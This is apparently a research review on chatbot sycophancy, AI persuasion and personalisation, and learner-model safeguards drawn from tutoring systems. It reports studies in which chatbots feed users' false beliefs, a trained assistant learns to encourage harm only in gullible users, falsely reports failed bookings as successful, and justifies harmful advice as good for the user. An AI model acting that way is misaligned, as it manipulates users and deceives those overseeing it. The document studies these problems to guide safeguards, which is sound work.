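Chandra and colleagues simulated 100-round conversations and varied the level of sycophancy, meaning the share of rounds in which the chatbot chose its reply to please the user instead of replying impartially. They ran 10,000 conversations at each level and counted how often the user became at least 99% confident that vaccines are dangerous, an outcome they call a catastrophic delusional spiral.

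They also compared two kinds of user. The naive user assumes the chatbot is impartial. The warned user knows how a sycophantic chatbot chooses its replies but not how often this chatbot chooses them that way, and estimates this during the conversation.

| | Naive user | Warned user |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot that can invent facts | Spirals rise from almost none without sycophancy to half of conversations at 100% sycophancy | Much rarer, but above the impartial level at 10% to 50% sycophancy |
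| Truthful chatbot | Less common than with invented facts, but above the impartial level even at 10% sycophancy | Rarer than for the naive user, but above the impartial level from 20% sycophancy |

So truthfulness and warnings both help, but even together they don't remove the problem. The formula above gives an idea of the scale. If conversations had no time limit, a truthful chatbot that was sycophantic in every round would eventually lead about 15% of naive users to 99% confidence in the false view, compared with under 1% for an impartial chatbot.

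Warned users quickly noticed a chatbot that invented support for everything they said, and spirals became rarer once sycophancy reached about 60%. A chatbot that only selected which truths to tell was harder to detect, and it was more dangerous to warned users than one that could invent facts. Chandra and colleagues compare this to an economics result in which a prosecutor can raise the conviction rate by acting strategically, even if the judge knows the strategy.

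Chandra and colleagues present their rational user as an upper limit on how well real people could resist. That limit holds only for people with no other source of information. A real user can ask a doctor or read a newspaper, which the user in the model can't do. They chose the values 3/5 and 2/5 arbitrarily, though they report that the general pattern doesn't depend strongly on such choices.

### Changing the chatbot's goal

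Now suppose the chatbot chooses the fact that most increases the user's confidence in the true answer, rather than in the view they just expressed. Nothing else about the conversation changes. Unlike the chatbot in the original model, this one has to know the answer, as an algebra tutor does.

This chatbot reports an accurate fact whenever it has at least one, which is 1 − (2/5)² = 84% of the time. A naive user needs to see 12 more accurate facts than misleading ones to reach 99% confidence in the truth. That takes about 18 rounds on average with this chatbot, compared with 60 with an impartial one. The same procedure for choosing facts that produced delusions can therefore also teach users the truth quickly and effectively.

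The tutor still hides evidence against its conclusion. If it is wrong about the answer, it will report misleading facts in 64% of rounds, and the user will become 99% confident in the false view after about 43 rounds on average. A more cautious tutor could report both facts every time. The user would then become 99% confident in the truth after 30 rounds on average, even if the tutor didn't know the answer. The user would also have nothing to object to afterwards, because the tutor withheld nothing. Real teachers can't present every fact about vaccines, but they can try to choose a representative selection.

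### How little the chatbot needs to know

The sycophantic chatbot in this model keeps no record of the user's beliefs and needs only the opinion the user has just voiced. If the user says vaccines are dangerous, a misleading fact always supports that view more than an accurate one, because the misleading fact raises the user's odds on "dangerous" and the accurate one lowers them, whatever those odds were. A user who was 10% confident that vaccines are dangerous would therefore get the same reply as one who was 90% confident, if both voiced the same view.

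A developer therefore would not prevent this harm by refusing to build a richer model of users' beliefs, because an assistant always has the message it is answering. Limits on what an assistant may store could still reduce other risks, but they would not stop this feedback loop.

An experiment with real people suggests that choosing examples to fit a person's latest guess can do harm. In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, Batista and Griffiths (2026) asked 557 participants to work out the rule behind the sequence 2-4-6. The rule was that all three numbers must be even. Over three rounds, participants told a chatbot built on GPT-5.1 their guess, and it gave them more sequences. If someone guessed "increases by two", a chatbot instructed to confirm the guess might offer 8-10-12. That sequence fits the rule but doesn't help the person see that their guess is too narrow.

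| How the chatbot chose sequences | Participants who found the rule |
|---|---|
| At random from a list, ignoring the guess | 29.5% |
| To contradict the guess | 14.1% |
| No instructions about sequences, but told to be agreeable | 11.8% |
| To confirm the guess | 8.4% |
| Ordinary GPT-5.1 | 5.9% |

Ordinary GPT-5.1 also inflated participants' confidence about as much as the deliberately sycophantic versions did. The difference between confirming and contradicting the participant's guess was not statistically significant, but the difference between ordinary GPT-5.1 and random sequences was large and clear. Participants learned best from the random sequences, which did not depend on what they believed.

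Chat logs from people who reported psychological harm from chatbots are also consistent with a feedback loop. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) analysed 391,562 messages in the logs of 19 such people and found signs of sycophancy in more than 80% of the chatbots' messages. *The Dynamics of Delusion* (2026) found that a statistical model of such conversations in which users and chatbots influenced each other fitted much better than one that left out the chatbot's influence on the user. These logs come only from people who had bad experiences, so they can't show how common delusional spirals are, and a good statistical fit doesn't prove that the chatbots caused the delusions.

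### When a detailed model helps the persuader

In Chandra and colleagues' model, the user's prior beliefs don't affect the choice of fact because there is only one question and each fact bears on it separately. Prior beliefs matter more when a fact's effect depends on what the person already knows and wants. Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2026) designed a game where this is the case in *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind*.

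In the game, a persuader tries to get another player, the target, to choose one of three policy proposals. Each proposal affects three things, such as the safety of AI and the speed of its development, and the two players value these differently. The persuader knows all the effects, while the target knows only some. The researchers arranged the proposals so that the target would

- choose C, for example, based on what they know at the start;
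- choose A, the persuader's favourite, after learning two particular facts;
- choose B after learning everything.

The persuader can therefore win by telling the truth selectively. This clearly fails the test of endorsement, because a target who saw what the persuader had left out would no longer choose A.

OpenAI's reasoning model o3 played this game against a program that answered questions truthfully and changed its choice only in response to relevant information. When o3 was given a model of what the program knew and valued, it did extremely well. When it had to find this out by asking, it did no better than chance. Human persuaders did moderately well in both cases.

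With human targets, however, o3 was more persuasive than human persuaders, including when the targets' real opinions were at stake. Its lead was statistically significant when it could see information about the target's knowledge and values. Moore and colleagues suggest that a persuader can use rhetoric instead of reasoning carefully about what a person thinks. Models newer than o3 may also be better at asking the right questions, in which case they would gain less from a ready-made user model.

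### What personal information adds to persuasion

*On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) reports the best-known experiment on personalised persuasion. In the experiment, 900 participants debated political and social questions for about ten minutes with either another person or GPT-4. In half the debates, the opponent received the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. Participants who debated GPT-4 with this information had 81% higher odds of agreeing more with their opponent afterwards than those who debated a person without it. The information gave human opponents no detectable advantage.

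That comparison mixes the effect of personalisation with the effect of debating an AI. Comparing GPT-4 with and without the personal information separates them. The paper originally reported a significant difference, but Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) acknowledged a calculation error in an *Author Correction*. The information raised the odds by an estimated 48.7% (95% confidence interval −2.9% to +127.6%), so the experiment is compatible with no benefit or with more than doubling the odds.

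Hackenburg and colleagues got a much more precise estimate from 76,977 UK adults. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation with one of 19 language models. Some models received the participant's initial rating and a written explanation of it, which amounts to a simple user-belief model. The researchers also trained some models on this information and on demographic and political details. Across these methods, personalisation added 0.43 points on average (95% confidence interval 0.22 to 0.64), which was less than other changes added, and no single method added more than one point.

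| Change | Added persuasion, in points out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Personal information | 0.4 |
| Ten times as much computing power for training (estimated) | 1.6 |
| Instruction to use facts and evidence, compared with a basic instruction | 2.3 |
| Choosing each reply with a separate model trained to predict persuasion (open models) | 2.3 |
| Conversation with GPT-4o, compared with reading a message it wrote | 2.9 |
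| Newer version of GPT-4o, compared with an older one | 3.5 |

The typical conversation moved opinions by about 9 points, so personal information accounted for roughly a twentieth of that. Knowing what someone thinks may still help a model persuade them. Even without a profile, a model reads the person's messages and can respond to their objections, so the 0.43 points measure only what a profile adds to a conversation that already reveals a lot. Adapting to the person may also partly explain why conversations persuaded more than written messages, although the study didn't separate this from the other differences between them.

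A persuader also needs an accurate profile. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026) tested charity appeals written for the reader, for nobody in particular, or for a different kind of person. Personalised appeals raised more money than generic ones in only one of its two studies. In both studies, appeals written for a different kind of person did worse than the other two types. Tutors often misjudge what a student believes, so a manipulative assistant that relied on its guesses about a user might often be less persuasive than one that made a generic appeal.

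Few studies have tested this question directly. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) included only one study that explicitly implemented personalisation.

### Predicting whose beliefs will change

To target people well, an assistant would need some idea of how they will react. Shen and colleagues tested how well language models can predict people's reactions. They had 1,035 people discuss everyday questions with GPT-4o, such as whether to start investing or whether mental health apps help. In four of the six versions of the experiment, GPT-4o had a list of manipulative tactics and a secret aim, such as pushing paid products or making the user more dependent on the chatbot. When the aim was harmful, participants had about twice the odds of moving towards the harmful belief.

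Four language models then read each conversation, along with the participant's initial rating of a related statement, and predicted the final rating. The correlation between predicted and actual changes was between 0.38 and 0.46, so the predictions contained some information about how ratings changed. But the predicted final ratings were off by 14 to 17 points on average. Participants' ratings changed by about 16 points on average, up or down, so always predicting "no change" would have been about as accurate on this measure.

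Adding the participant's demographic details and personality scores raised one model's correlation only from 0.38 to 0.42 and barely changed the others. This suggests that a general profile is a poor guide to who will change their mind. But the study tested GPT-4o and three other models that are now old, and the models had to predict the effect of a conversation rather than plan one.

Manipulative wording was also a poor guide to how much people's beliefs changed, since scores from most existing manipulation detectors had almost no relation to the size of the change. Akbulut and colleagues ran experiments with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India and similarly found that how often Gemini 3 Pro used manipulative tactics did not consistently predict how successful it was.

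### Training that rewards targeting

In the persuasion experiments, researchers told the AI what to argue for. An assistant could also learn to manipulate people without such an instruction, if its training rewards the results. Williams, Carroll and colleagues studied this in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024) by training small open models to earn thumbs-up ratings from simulated users. They started with models that already had safety training and repeatedly retrained them on the conversations with the best and worst ratings.

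In one setting, users told a chatbot therapist that they wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs or steal. Most users gave good ratings to sound advice, but some gave good ratings to encouragement. Even when only 2% of users favored encouragement, the model learned to encourage them and to behave properly with everyone else. It used cues in their background information that implied they were gullible or over-dependent on the chatbot. Removing the explicit references to gullibility did not change the result.

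Nobody had built a user model for this purpose, but training produced an implicit one because it improved the chatbot's ratings. If the chatbot had been unable to tell users apart, encouraging harm would have pleased 2% of them and displeased 98%, so training would have discouraged it. By distinguishing the two groups, the chatbot could get good ratings from both. This required predicting who would reward a harmful reply, which is different from recording what each user believes about drugs.

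The researchers tried two ways of preventing this. Adding safety examples had little effect, even when they made up as much as 75% of the training data. Using another language model to filter harmful conversations out of the data worked better in some settings, but backfired in one where the assistant booked travel. The booking system always failed, and the original training had taught the assistant to falsely claim that the booking had succeeded. With the filter, it learned to talk users out of travelling instead, for example by questioning whether they wanted to visit New York in such bad weather.

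A model trained with users of whom 2% were susceptible scored about the same as the original on standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language, so those tests did not reveal the problem. When the researchers had a model write out its reasoning before replying, it almost always justified its harmful advice as good for the user. A sincere-sounding statement of good intentions is therefore not much evidence that an assistant is teaching the user rather than manipulating them.

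In these simulations, language models played the users, and the researchers decided what each group would reward. Real users would give less consistent feedback, and companies train assistants on many things besides user ratings. The experiments show that targeting can emerge from an ordinary-looking goal, but not how often it happens in real products.

### Small averages and concentrated harm

The large and small estimates of personalisation's effect conflict less than they seem to. Salvi and colleagues' large estimate is so imprecise that the true effect could be close to zero. Hackenburg and colleagues' small estimate is precise, so it deserves more weight for the case both studies examined, a single political conversation with an AI that has a fixed position to defend. It is good evidence that a personal profile does not make an AI irresistible in such conversations.

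The small average gain that Hackenburg and colleagues measured is much weaker evidence about the kind of harm that Williams and colleagues simulated. If personal information added 20 points of persuasion for 2% of people and nothing for everyone else, the average gain would be 0.4 points, almost exactly what Hackenburg and colleagues found. There is no sign that their result came from such a group, but the average can't rule it out.

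The AI's goal also differs between the two situations. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, it had to move everyone towards an assigned position, including people who strongly disagreed. An assistant optimised for good ratings can choose whom to influence and in which direction, and agreeing with a belief someone already holds takes less skill than changing it. It may also talk to the same person for months. Experiments on personalisation have mostly measured the effect of a single conversation or message, so they provide little evidence about what an assistant could do with a model it refines over hundreds of conversations.

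## Which safeguards does tutoring research suggest?

The best-supported safeguard is to show people the system's model of their beliefs and let them challenge it. In tutoring systems, this has often made students better judges of what they know, though it has raised test scores less reliably. Good evidence also supports withdrawing help as students improve. But designers built these safeguards to help students learn, not to restrain a system whose owner might profit from the user's mistakes.

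### Showing students the model

An open learner model is a learner model that the student can see and, in some designs, question or correct. Kay, Bartimote and colleagues (2022), in *Enhancing learning by Open Learner Model (OLM) driven data design*, credit the general idea to John Self, who argued for bypassing the problem of student modelling.

The simplest kind is a skill meter like the Lisp tutor's, which has one bar for each rule, shaded to show the probability that the student knows it. In the algebra tutor's skill meter, a student who went from 2x = 12 to x = 10 would see the bar for division shrink.

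In *Learner Control*, Kay gives several reasons to let learners see the system's model of them. People should have access to information about themselves, and they can spot errors when a system infers too much from too little. Programmers become more accountable if they know the learner will look. Seeing the model may also lead students to reflect on what they know and plan what to study.

Most of the trials concern this last benefit. *Evaluating the Effect of Open Student Models on Self-Assessment* (Mitrovic and Martin, 2007) studied skill meters in two tutors, including SQL-Tutor, which teaches a database language. Long and Aleven's *Students' Understanding of Their Student Model* reports that the meters in SQL-Tutor improved both learning and self-assessment, especially among weaker students. *Impact of Open Social Student Modeling on Self-Assessment of Performance* (Somyürek and Brusilovsky,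 2015) followed graduate students through 11 weeks of a database course. Open models improved self-assessment, whether or not the display also let students compare themselves with classmates.

The evidence on learning is weaker. In one trial of SQL-Tutor, students who could see their models did not score significantly higher on the final test overall. Only the weaker students did better than their counterparts without access, but a difference in one subgroup can easily arise by chance. Two classroom experiments with 302 students in grades 7 and 8 tested an equation tutor whose open model prompted students to assess themselves. The open model raised learning in the smaller experiment. In the larger one, it helped only when students also shared control over which problem came next.

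Richer displays of a tutor's model of the student may not add much. In *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Multiple Open Student Models in EER-Tutor*, Duan, Mitrovic and Churcher (2010) gave one group skill meters and another group the same meters plus lists, hierarchies and maps of concepts. They conclude that letting students see the model helps them learn, but both groups could see it, so comparing the groups can't show how much it helps. In *Open learner models and pedagogical strategies in higher education*, Robles Mucho, Andrade-Girón and colleagues (2026) reviewed 26 studies and describe consistent benefits, but they did not pool the results statistically.

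### What students do with the bars

Skill meters motivate students, though not always to learn. Corbett and colleagues describe a long field study by Janet Schofield in a Pittsburgh classroom, where students came to class on time or early, often worked past the bell, and competed to fill their bars and get skills ticked off first. The ticks could also give away answers, as in the Lisp tutor, because students could choose an operator simply because it had no tick yet. Corbett and colleagues did not count how many students did this.

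Long and Aleven surveyed 47 high-school students who had used Carnegie Mellon's mathematics tutors for at least three years. Twenty-eight said they looked at the skill bars after every problem. For 35 of the students, the researchers picked one skill the tutor rated above 0.6 and one it rated below 0.4, and asked the student to rate their own mastery of each from 1 to 7. The students' ratings averaged 5.0 for the skills the tutor rated high and 5.2 for those it rated low.

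Long and Aleven suggest that students misjudged themselves or did not understand the short skill names, some of which confused even their teacher. They assume that the tutor's estimates were accurate, which is doubtful because such estimates only weakly predicted individual Lisp students' scores. Either way, the students had watched the bars for years and their ratings still did not match the tutor's. The teacher wrote that the students were "just concerned with getting their bars yellow".

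An assistant should avoid displaying its user model as a score. A counter of remaining misconceptions, for example, would encourage users to accept corrections just to lower the count.

### Letting students answer back

A student who disagrees with a skill meter can do nothing about it except answer more problems. In Long and Aleven's survey, 30 of the 47 students said they sometimes disagreed. Later designs let students respond, and these designs differ mainly in how they settle disputes.

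| System | What the student can do | What happens if they still disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Skill meter | Look at the estimate | The software's estimate stands |
| EER-Tutor | Challenge an estimate | The student answers a test question, and the software decides |
| Mr Collins | Argue, offer evidence or compromise | The software stores both views separately |
| xOLM | Challenge the estimate or the evidence for it | The student's view prevails |
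| EI-OSM | Add evidence or another explanation | A teacher decides |

Mr Collins, a language tutor from 1995, uses a negotiated model, in which the student and the software have the same moves available and either can challenge the other. *CALMsystem*, by Kerly, Ellis and Bull, describes a later system in which the student negotiates with a chatbot. In a trial with 25 children aged 10 and 11, some could only look at their models, while others could also discuss them with the chatbot. Both groups became more accurate at judging their own knowledge, and the group with the chatbot improved significantly more.

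Most other trials of negotiated models had about ten participants and mainly recorded whether students liked the system. In a larger trial, Diego Zapata-Rivera and Jim Greer let 110 children aged 10 to 12 discuss and change a model of their knowledge of cell biology. The children tended to raise their estimated knowledge rather than lower it, which gives some reason for caution. Robles Mucho and colleagues also warn that students who can edit their models need guidance to prevent misjudgement and overconfidence.

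Kay's solution is to label each piece of information by its source, so that the model separates what students say about themselves from what the software observes as they solve problems. A student can then claim to know the division rule without erasing the record of x = 10. An assistant could do the same, but it would have much less evidence to compare with the user's claims, because most users never solve problems in their conversations with it.

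### Asking before telling

A diagnostic question is useful only if people with different beliefs would answer it differently. IDebuggy's subtraction problems met this condition, but "Do you understand?" usually doesn't.

Suppose an assistant estimates that the user with the cold is equally likely to believe that antibiotics kill viruses or that bacteria cause colds. It tells the user that a virus causes flu and asks whether antibiotics would help. If 90% of people with the first belief and 20% of people with the second would say yes, a yes raises the probability of the first belief from 50% to 82%, and a no raises the probability of the second from 50% to 89%. If both groups would say yes equally often to "Do you understand?", the answer leaves the estimate at 50%.

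On average, the flu question lets the assistant pick the right belief 85% of the time instead of 50%. But when one sentence can correct both beliefs, asking the question only delays the answer. Tutoring research also provides stronger evidence that such questions improve diagnosis than that they improve learning.

Asking matters more when the possible explanations call for conflicting replies. The user may be using "cold" loosely for a bacterial infection that a doctor diagnosed and prescribed antibiotics for. Telling this user that antibiotics are useless could lead them to stop a treatment they need. The assistant can ask "Did a doctor prescribe them, and what for?" to distinguish this user from one who mistakenly believes antibiotics treat colds.

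### Acting on uncertainty

Tutoring systems often settle on one view of what a student knows too early or keep it too long. Standard knowledge tracing leaves out forgetting, so a skill mastered in September still counts as mastered in June. An assistant's record of its user's beliefs needs to allow for several explanations at once and for beliefs that change.

A simple way to let an estimate expire is to move it gradually towards what the assistant would guess about a stranger:

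c(t) = b + (c₀ − b) × 2^(−t/h),

where c₀ is the original confidence that the user holds the belief, b is the share of people in general who hold it, t is the time since the last evidence, and h is the time in which half of the difference disappears. If c₀ is 80%, b is 30% and h is six months, the estimate falls to 55% after six months and to about 43% after a year.

The right value of h depends on the belief. It could be days for a subtraction error but decades for a belief about antibiotics. A wish to avoid dairy while cooking for a guest should probably expire with the conversation. Nobody has measured these values for assistants' users, so developers would have to start with rough guesses and adjust them when users correct what the assistant has recorded about them.

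The confidence an assistant needs before acting also depends on the action. If acting brings a benefit B when the user holds the belief and does harm C when they don't, the assistant should act when its confidence is above C / (B + C). Mentioning in passing that viruses cause colds does almost no harm, so if C is a tenth of B, about 9% confidence is enough. If a reply accuses the user of a specific mistake and C is twice B, the threshold is 67%. The mastery tutors use a single threshold of 0.95 for every skill, which is simpler but treats all errors as equally harmful.

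### Withdrawing help as competence grows

Help that benefits a beginner can hold back someone more advanced, which education researchers call the expertise reversal effect. In 2010, Ron Salden, Vincent Aleven and colleagues reported two experiments on this with a Carnegie Mellon tutor. One version gradually replaced worked examples with problems on a fixed schedule, and another did so based on how well each student understood the examples. Students learned most with the adaptive version and least with the standard tutor, which had no examples.

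This is one of the clearer cases in which a learner model improves teaching, and it doesn't require the tutor to diagnose a false belief. It also addresses the problem seen with GPT Base in the Turkish trial.

An assistant rarely sees what a user can do alone. If someone stops asking how to write a formula in a spreadsheet, they may have learned how, given up or switched to another assistant. Many users also don't want to learn. A person who asks for a translation of a letter usually just wants the translation, even if they have asked for many before. Withdrawing help therefore makes sense only if the user has chosen to learn the skill, and the user should be able to reverse that choice at any time.

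### Detecting students who game the hints

Students game a tutoring system when they exploit its hints and feedback to get answers without working them out. They may click through every hint to reach the last one, or try numbers until the software accepts one. Ryan Baker and colleagues found in 2004 that students who often did this scored substantially lower on a later test than students with similar prior knowledge who never did.

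Software can detect gaming from its timing, for example when a student requests the next hint too soon to have read the last one. Jason Walonoski and Neil Heffernan displayed a graph of each student's actions that made gaming easy to see. According to Long and Aleven, students gamed less but did not learn significantly more, so discouraging gaming does not ensure that students adopt a useful habit instead.

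Detectors also make mistakes. Suppose 10% of students are gaming, and the software flags 80% of them and 10% of the others. Only 47% of the flagged students would be gaming. Kay describes players of West, the arithmetic board game, who deliberately made odd moves to find out how the coach worked. A tutor's response should therefore do no harm to an honest student. For instance, the tutor could ask the student to explain the step rather than lock the hints.

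Asking a general assistant for the answer counts as gaming only if the user has said they want to learn. Typing "I understand now" to get past a question is a closer equivalent to gaming a tutor, and an assistant should not record it as evidence that the user's belief has changed.

### Giving teachers a view

A teacher who sees the learner model can notice errors that the software misses. *Does Interpretability of Knowledge Tracing Models Support Teacher Decision Making?* (Khalid, Deriyeva and Paaßen, 2025) used simulated students, whose true ability the researchers knew, to test how much this helps. It compared two interpretable models, Bayesian knowledge tracing and performance factors analysis, with a neural model, deep knowledge tracing.

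When software chose the tasks, students reached mastery after 6 tasks with the two interpretable models and after a median of 14 with the neural model. The neural model stopped too early in 24% of cases, and most of its other runs continued to the researchers' limit of 30 tasks.

The researchers then had 12 teachers choose the tasks and decide when to stop. The simulated students were camels learning to travel in space, so that the teachers couldn't rely on what they knew about a subject. The teachers rated the interpretable models as more usable and trustworthy, but the number of tasks needed for mastery hardly differed between models. Teachers stopped too early in 16% of runs with the Bayesian model (about six runs) and 3% with the neural model (about one).

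That last difference means little with so few runs, but the main result suggests that human judgement made up for a poor model. It also shows that people can trust a display more without making better decisions with it.

Most users of an assistant have no teacher, and showing someone else a record of their beliefs creates a new privacy problem. Even students are divided about sharing theirs. When 50 master's students could choose who saw their models in UMPTEEN, a programming system, 28 opened them to instructors, including 13 who did so anonymously. A school could reasonably see a pupil's model in a study tool, but for a general assistant, outside reviewers could look at totals instead, such as how often the assistant left a recorded false belief uncorrected.

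### From skill meters to chatbot dashboards

In 2024, Yida Chen and colleagues built a dashboard that applied the open learner model to a chatbot. It showed users estimates of their traits, such as age and education, and let them change an estimate to alter the chatbot's replies. But it did not show what users believed about any subject.

More recent tools display specific statements in ordinary language. *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues, 2026) presents the Reflective Layer, a tool that reads a person's exported ChatGPT history. It first extracts facts the person has stated, then infers things they haven't, and gives each inference a degree of confidence and links to the messages it is based on. For example, it might infer from a request for help with a sick-leave email that the user feels pressure to work while ill.

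Eighteen regular ChatGPT users looked through the inferences about themselves and each rated about 12, for a total of 215. They rated 77% as accurate and were mostly comfortable with them, with an average comfort rating of 4.0 out of 5. But 14 of the 18 were uncomfortable with at least one.

Some of the inferences that made participants uncomfortable were wrong. When one participant pasted in a job advertisement, the tool treated a detail from it as a fact about the participant. It also treated another participant's single request as a lasting habit. Other inferences were right, but participants didn't want the system to have that information. Participants wanted to correct the wrong inferences and restrict the right ones, and they wanted inferences tied to a single task to expire.

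They also cared who would use the inferences. Average comfort was 3.75 out of 5 if the AI platform used them to improve conversations, 2.58 if advertisers used them, and 2.34 if outside tools used them to act for the user. Monteiro and colleagues therefore propose separate controls for accepting an inference, keeping it and passing it on. They acknowledge that constant requests for permission would become a burden.

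The sample was small, fairly young and very familiar with AI. Participants chose half of the inferences they rated, and the tool selected the others because they seemed sensitive, so 77% does not estimate the tool's general accuracy. The inferences concerned people's identity, traits, interests, habits, relationships and goals, not false beliefs about the world. People might react differently to entries about their mistaken beliefs. Of 67 university students who had used one open learner model, 58 wanted to see their misconceptions, but these students were taking a course and expected correction.

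### One entry that the user can correct

An entry for the user who thinks antibiotics cure colds could combine several of these safeguards.

| Part of the entry | What it contains |
|---|---|
| Belief | Antibiotics will clear up a cold |
| Evidence | "I think antibiotics will clear up my cold", with a link to the message |
| Source | The user said it |
| Confidence that the user believes it | 80%, falling over time |
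| Possible reasons | Thinks antibiotics kill viruses; thinks bacteria cause colds; recovered while taking them before |
| Assistant's own view | False, because viruses cause colds |
| Status | Not yet corrected |
| Permitted use | Answering this user's health questions; no advertising |

The user can change everything in the entry except the assistant's own view. They can dispute that view, but the assistant should check the objection rather than simply accept it. The assistant can store both positions, as Mr Collins does.

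If the user opens the entry and writes, "I was translating a leaflet", the assistant should delete the belief, because the user knows far better than the assistant why they typed the sentence. If the user writes, "I don't think that any more", the assistant should lower its confidence in the entry and record that the user volunteered this. It doesn't need to test the user, though it could still mention viruses if the subject came up again.

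If the user writes, "It's true, my doctor prescribed them", the assistant should ask what the doctor diagnosed. It might be a bacterial infection, in which case the original entry was wrong about the user's situation. If the doctor prescribed antibiotics for an ordinary cold, the assistant can explain why it disagrees and suggest asking the doctor for the reason.

The entry should also use words the user understands. Students often failed to understand skill names, and Kay points out that a person can't control a model whose terms they don't know. "Thinks antibiotics will clear up a cold" is much easier to correct than "misattributes viral aetiology". The assistant should also show the entry when it affects a reply, since few people will search a settings page for their own mistakes.

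### What visibility does not solve

Users may edit the assistant's model of them to get more flattering replies. Someone could delete every entry about a mistake and add "has expert knowledge of medicine" or "is usually right in arguments". A false claim of mastery in an algebra tutor soon leads to problems the student can't solve, but in an assistant it may just lead to more agreement. The experiments that strengthened an AI model's assumption that the user was right increased some kinds of social sycophancy. Labelling these entries as the user's own claims would help only if the assistant's policy gave them little weight when judging facts.

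The displayed model may also differ from the one used to produce the reply. A skill meter in the Lisp tutor shows the same probability that determines when practice ends. Monteiro and colleagues' tool has no such connection to ChatGPT, and they say it can't show what a deployed system would infer or use. Chen's dashboard had a more direct connection because it read the network's internal activity, but such readings can reflect a feature of the user's language rather than an assumption about the user. If a user deletes the antibiotics entry, the network may form the same estimate again from the next message.

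Even an accurate display of the user's estimated beliefs doesn't show how the assistant will use them. The entry "Thinks antibiotics will clear up a cold" could appear whether the assistant will correct the mistake or recommend a product that exploits it. To tell which, the user needs to know the assistant's goal and who pays for its recommendations.

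## How should an assistant that models beliefs be tested?

Developers should test three things separately: whether the assistant's estimate of a user's beliefs is right, whether the assistant responds well to that estimate, and whether the user ends up better informed. Researchers already have good tests of how assistants respond, but they have run them mostly with scripted users rather than real people. Nobody seems to have compared what people learn from the same assistant with and without a belief model. Such a trial would need about 390 people in each group.

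### Layered evaluation

Researchers who study software that adapts to each user call this approach layered evaluation. In 2001, the computer scientist Peter Brusilovsky and colleagues proposed judging a system's model of its user separately from the decisions it bases on that model. Later researchers added more layers, such as the quality of the data the system collects.

For the user who thinks antibiotics will clear up a cold, the main layers are:

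- the estimate: does the assistant's record match what the user believes?
- the decision: given a correct record, does the assistant correct the mistake?
- the outcome: a week later, without the assistant, does the user know that antibiotics don't work on colds?

A trial that measures only the outcome can show that an assistant failed but not why. Suppose an assistant detects 60% of its users' false beliefs and corrects 80% of those, and half of the corrections last. It then removes 0.6 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 24% of the false beliefs. Detecting every false belief would raise that to 40%, while correcting every detected one would raise it only to 30%. Developers who knew only the 24% might work on correction when improving detection could help more.

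Good results on one layer don't guarantee good results on the next. *Can Large Language Models Match Tutoring System Adaptivity?* (2025) notes that research on knowledge tracing with language models has looked at how well the models track students, but not at how they adjust their replies as students progress. A high score for decisions can also mislead. *The learner who does not learn* (2026) reports that optimising a language-model tutor for a measure of adaptivity made its tutoring worse. An assistant with a poor estimate of the user's beliefs may still help, for instance by correcting every misconception the user is likely to have.

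### Checking the estimate

To check an assistant's estimate of a user's beliefs, researchers need evidence the assistant hasn't seen. The study of circulatory-system tutors used pupils' drawings. Participants could first answer a private questionnaire about colds, vaccines and other everyday topics, then discuss related problems with the assistant. The researchers would then compare the assistant's record of each participant's beliefs with that participant's answers.

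Testers should count both the false beliefs the assistant missed and the ones it wrongly attributed to participants. Suppose participants hold 200 false beliefs and the assistant lists 100, of which participants actually hold 80. It has missed 120 and wrongly attributed 20. Reporting only that 80% of its entries were right would leave out the 120 it missed.

The researchers should also check that the assistant's record of users' beliefs is more accurate than assuming every user believes what most people believe. They should ask some participants to quote a relative, translate a leaflet or make a joke, to test whether the assistant records those words as the participant's own belief.

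### Tutors under pressure

*Sycophancy is an Educational Safety Risk* (Kasneci and Kasneci, 2026) uses a set of scripted conversations called EduFrameTrap to test a tutor's decision about how to respond. In each one, a student states a misconception, the tutor replies, the student pushes back, and the tutor replies again. The tutor fails if its last reply endorses the misconception or substantially blurs the correction. Because the student states the misconception outright, the tutor hardly has to estimate what the student believes.

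The student pushes back in one of three ways. The student can apply authority pressure by saying something like "my notes say I'm right", or social pressure with a plea that might be "please don't tell me I'm wrong". In the third, a context switch, the student defends the mistake with real technical terms that don't belong in an introductory course, such as terms from relativity in a lesson on everyday motion.

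Kasneci and Kasneci used language models to write 360 misconceptions in six subjects. They paired each misconception with every combination of the three kinds of pressure and three levels of student confidence, which gave 3,240 conversations. They reported how often two models gave in to the pressure in the 2,268 conversations set aside for the final test.

| Pressure | GPT-5.2 gave way | Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave way |
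|---|---|---|
| Authority | 16.8% | 15.3% |
| Social | 18.1% | 8.9% |
| Context switch | 7.7% | 17.9% |
| All conversations | 14.2% | 14.0% |

The models had almost identical overall rates but failed in different situations, so a developer couldn't tell what to fix from the overall rate alone. More assertive students did not generally get more agreement. Claude accepted misplaced technical terms most often when the student sounded least sure, at a rate of 27%.

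The rates also depend heavily on who judges the replies. Kasneci and Kasneci used the same two models as judges. GPT-5.2 marked none of its own replies as failures, while Claude marked 14% of them as failures. The researchers read all 530 replies on which the judges disagreed and decided that 520 were failures. They also checked 98 replies that both judges had passed and found 10 more failures. If failures were equally common among all the replies that both judges passed, the overall rate would be about 23% instead of 14%.

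Kasneci and Kasneci say that their test does not show harm to learning. The test also has a gap that matters for a belief model. The student is always wrong, so a tutor that never changed its mind would get a perfect score.

### When the student is right

*Check My Work?* (Arvin, 2025) tested how five OpenAI models respond to a student's right suggestions as well as wrong ones. Arvin gave the models 14,042 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a widely used test that covers 57 subjects. In the control version, the student suggested no answer. In the other versions, the student asked "Is it…?" about a right or wrong option, or hesitated between two options.

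The weakest model, GPT-4.1-nano, answered 68% of the questions correctly when the student didn't suggest an answer. Its accuracy rose by up to 14.7 percentage points when the student mentioned the right answer and fell by up to 15 when the student mentioned only wrong ones. It could therefore be right about 83% of the time for a student who already had the right idea and 53% of the time for one who didn't. This gap was about 30 points for GPT-4.1-nano and about 8 for GPT-4o.

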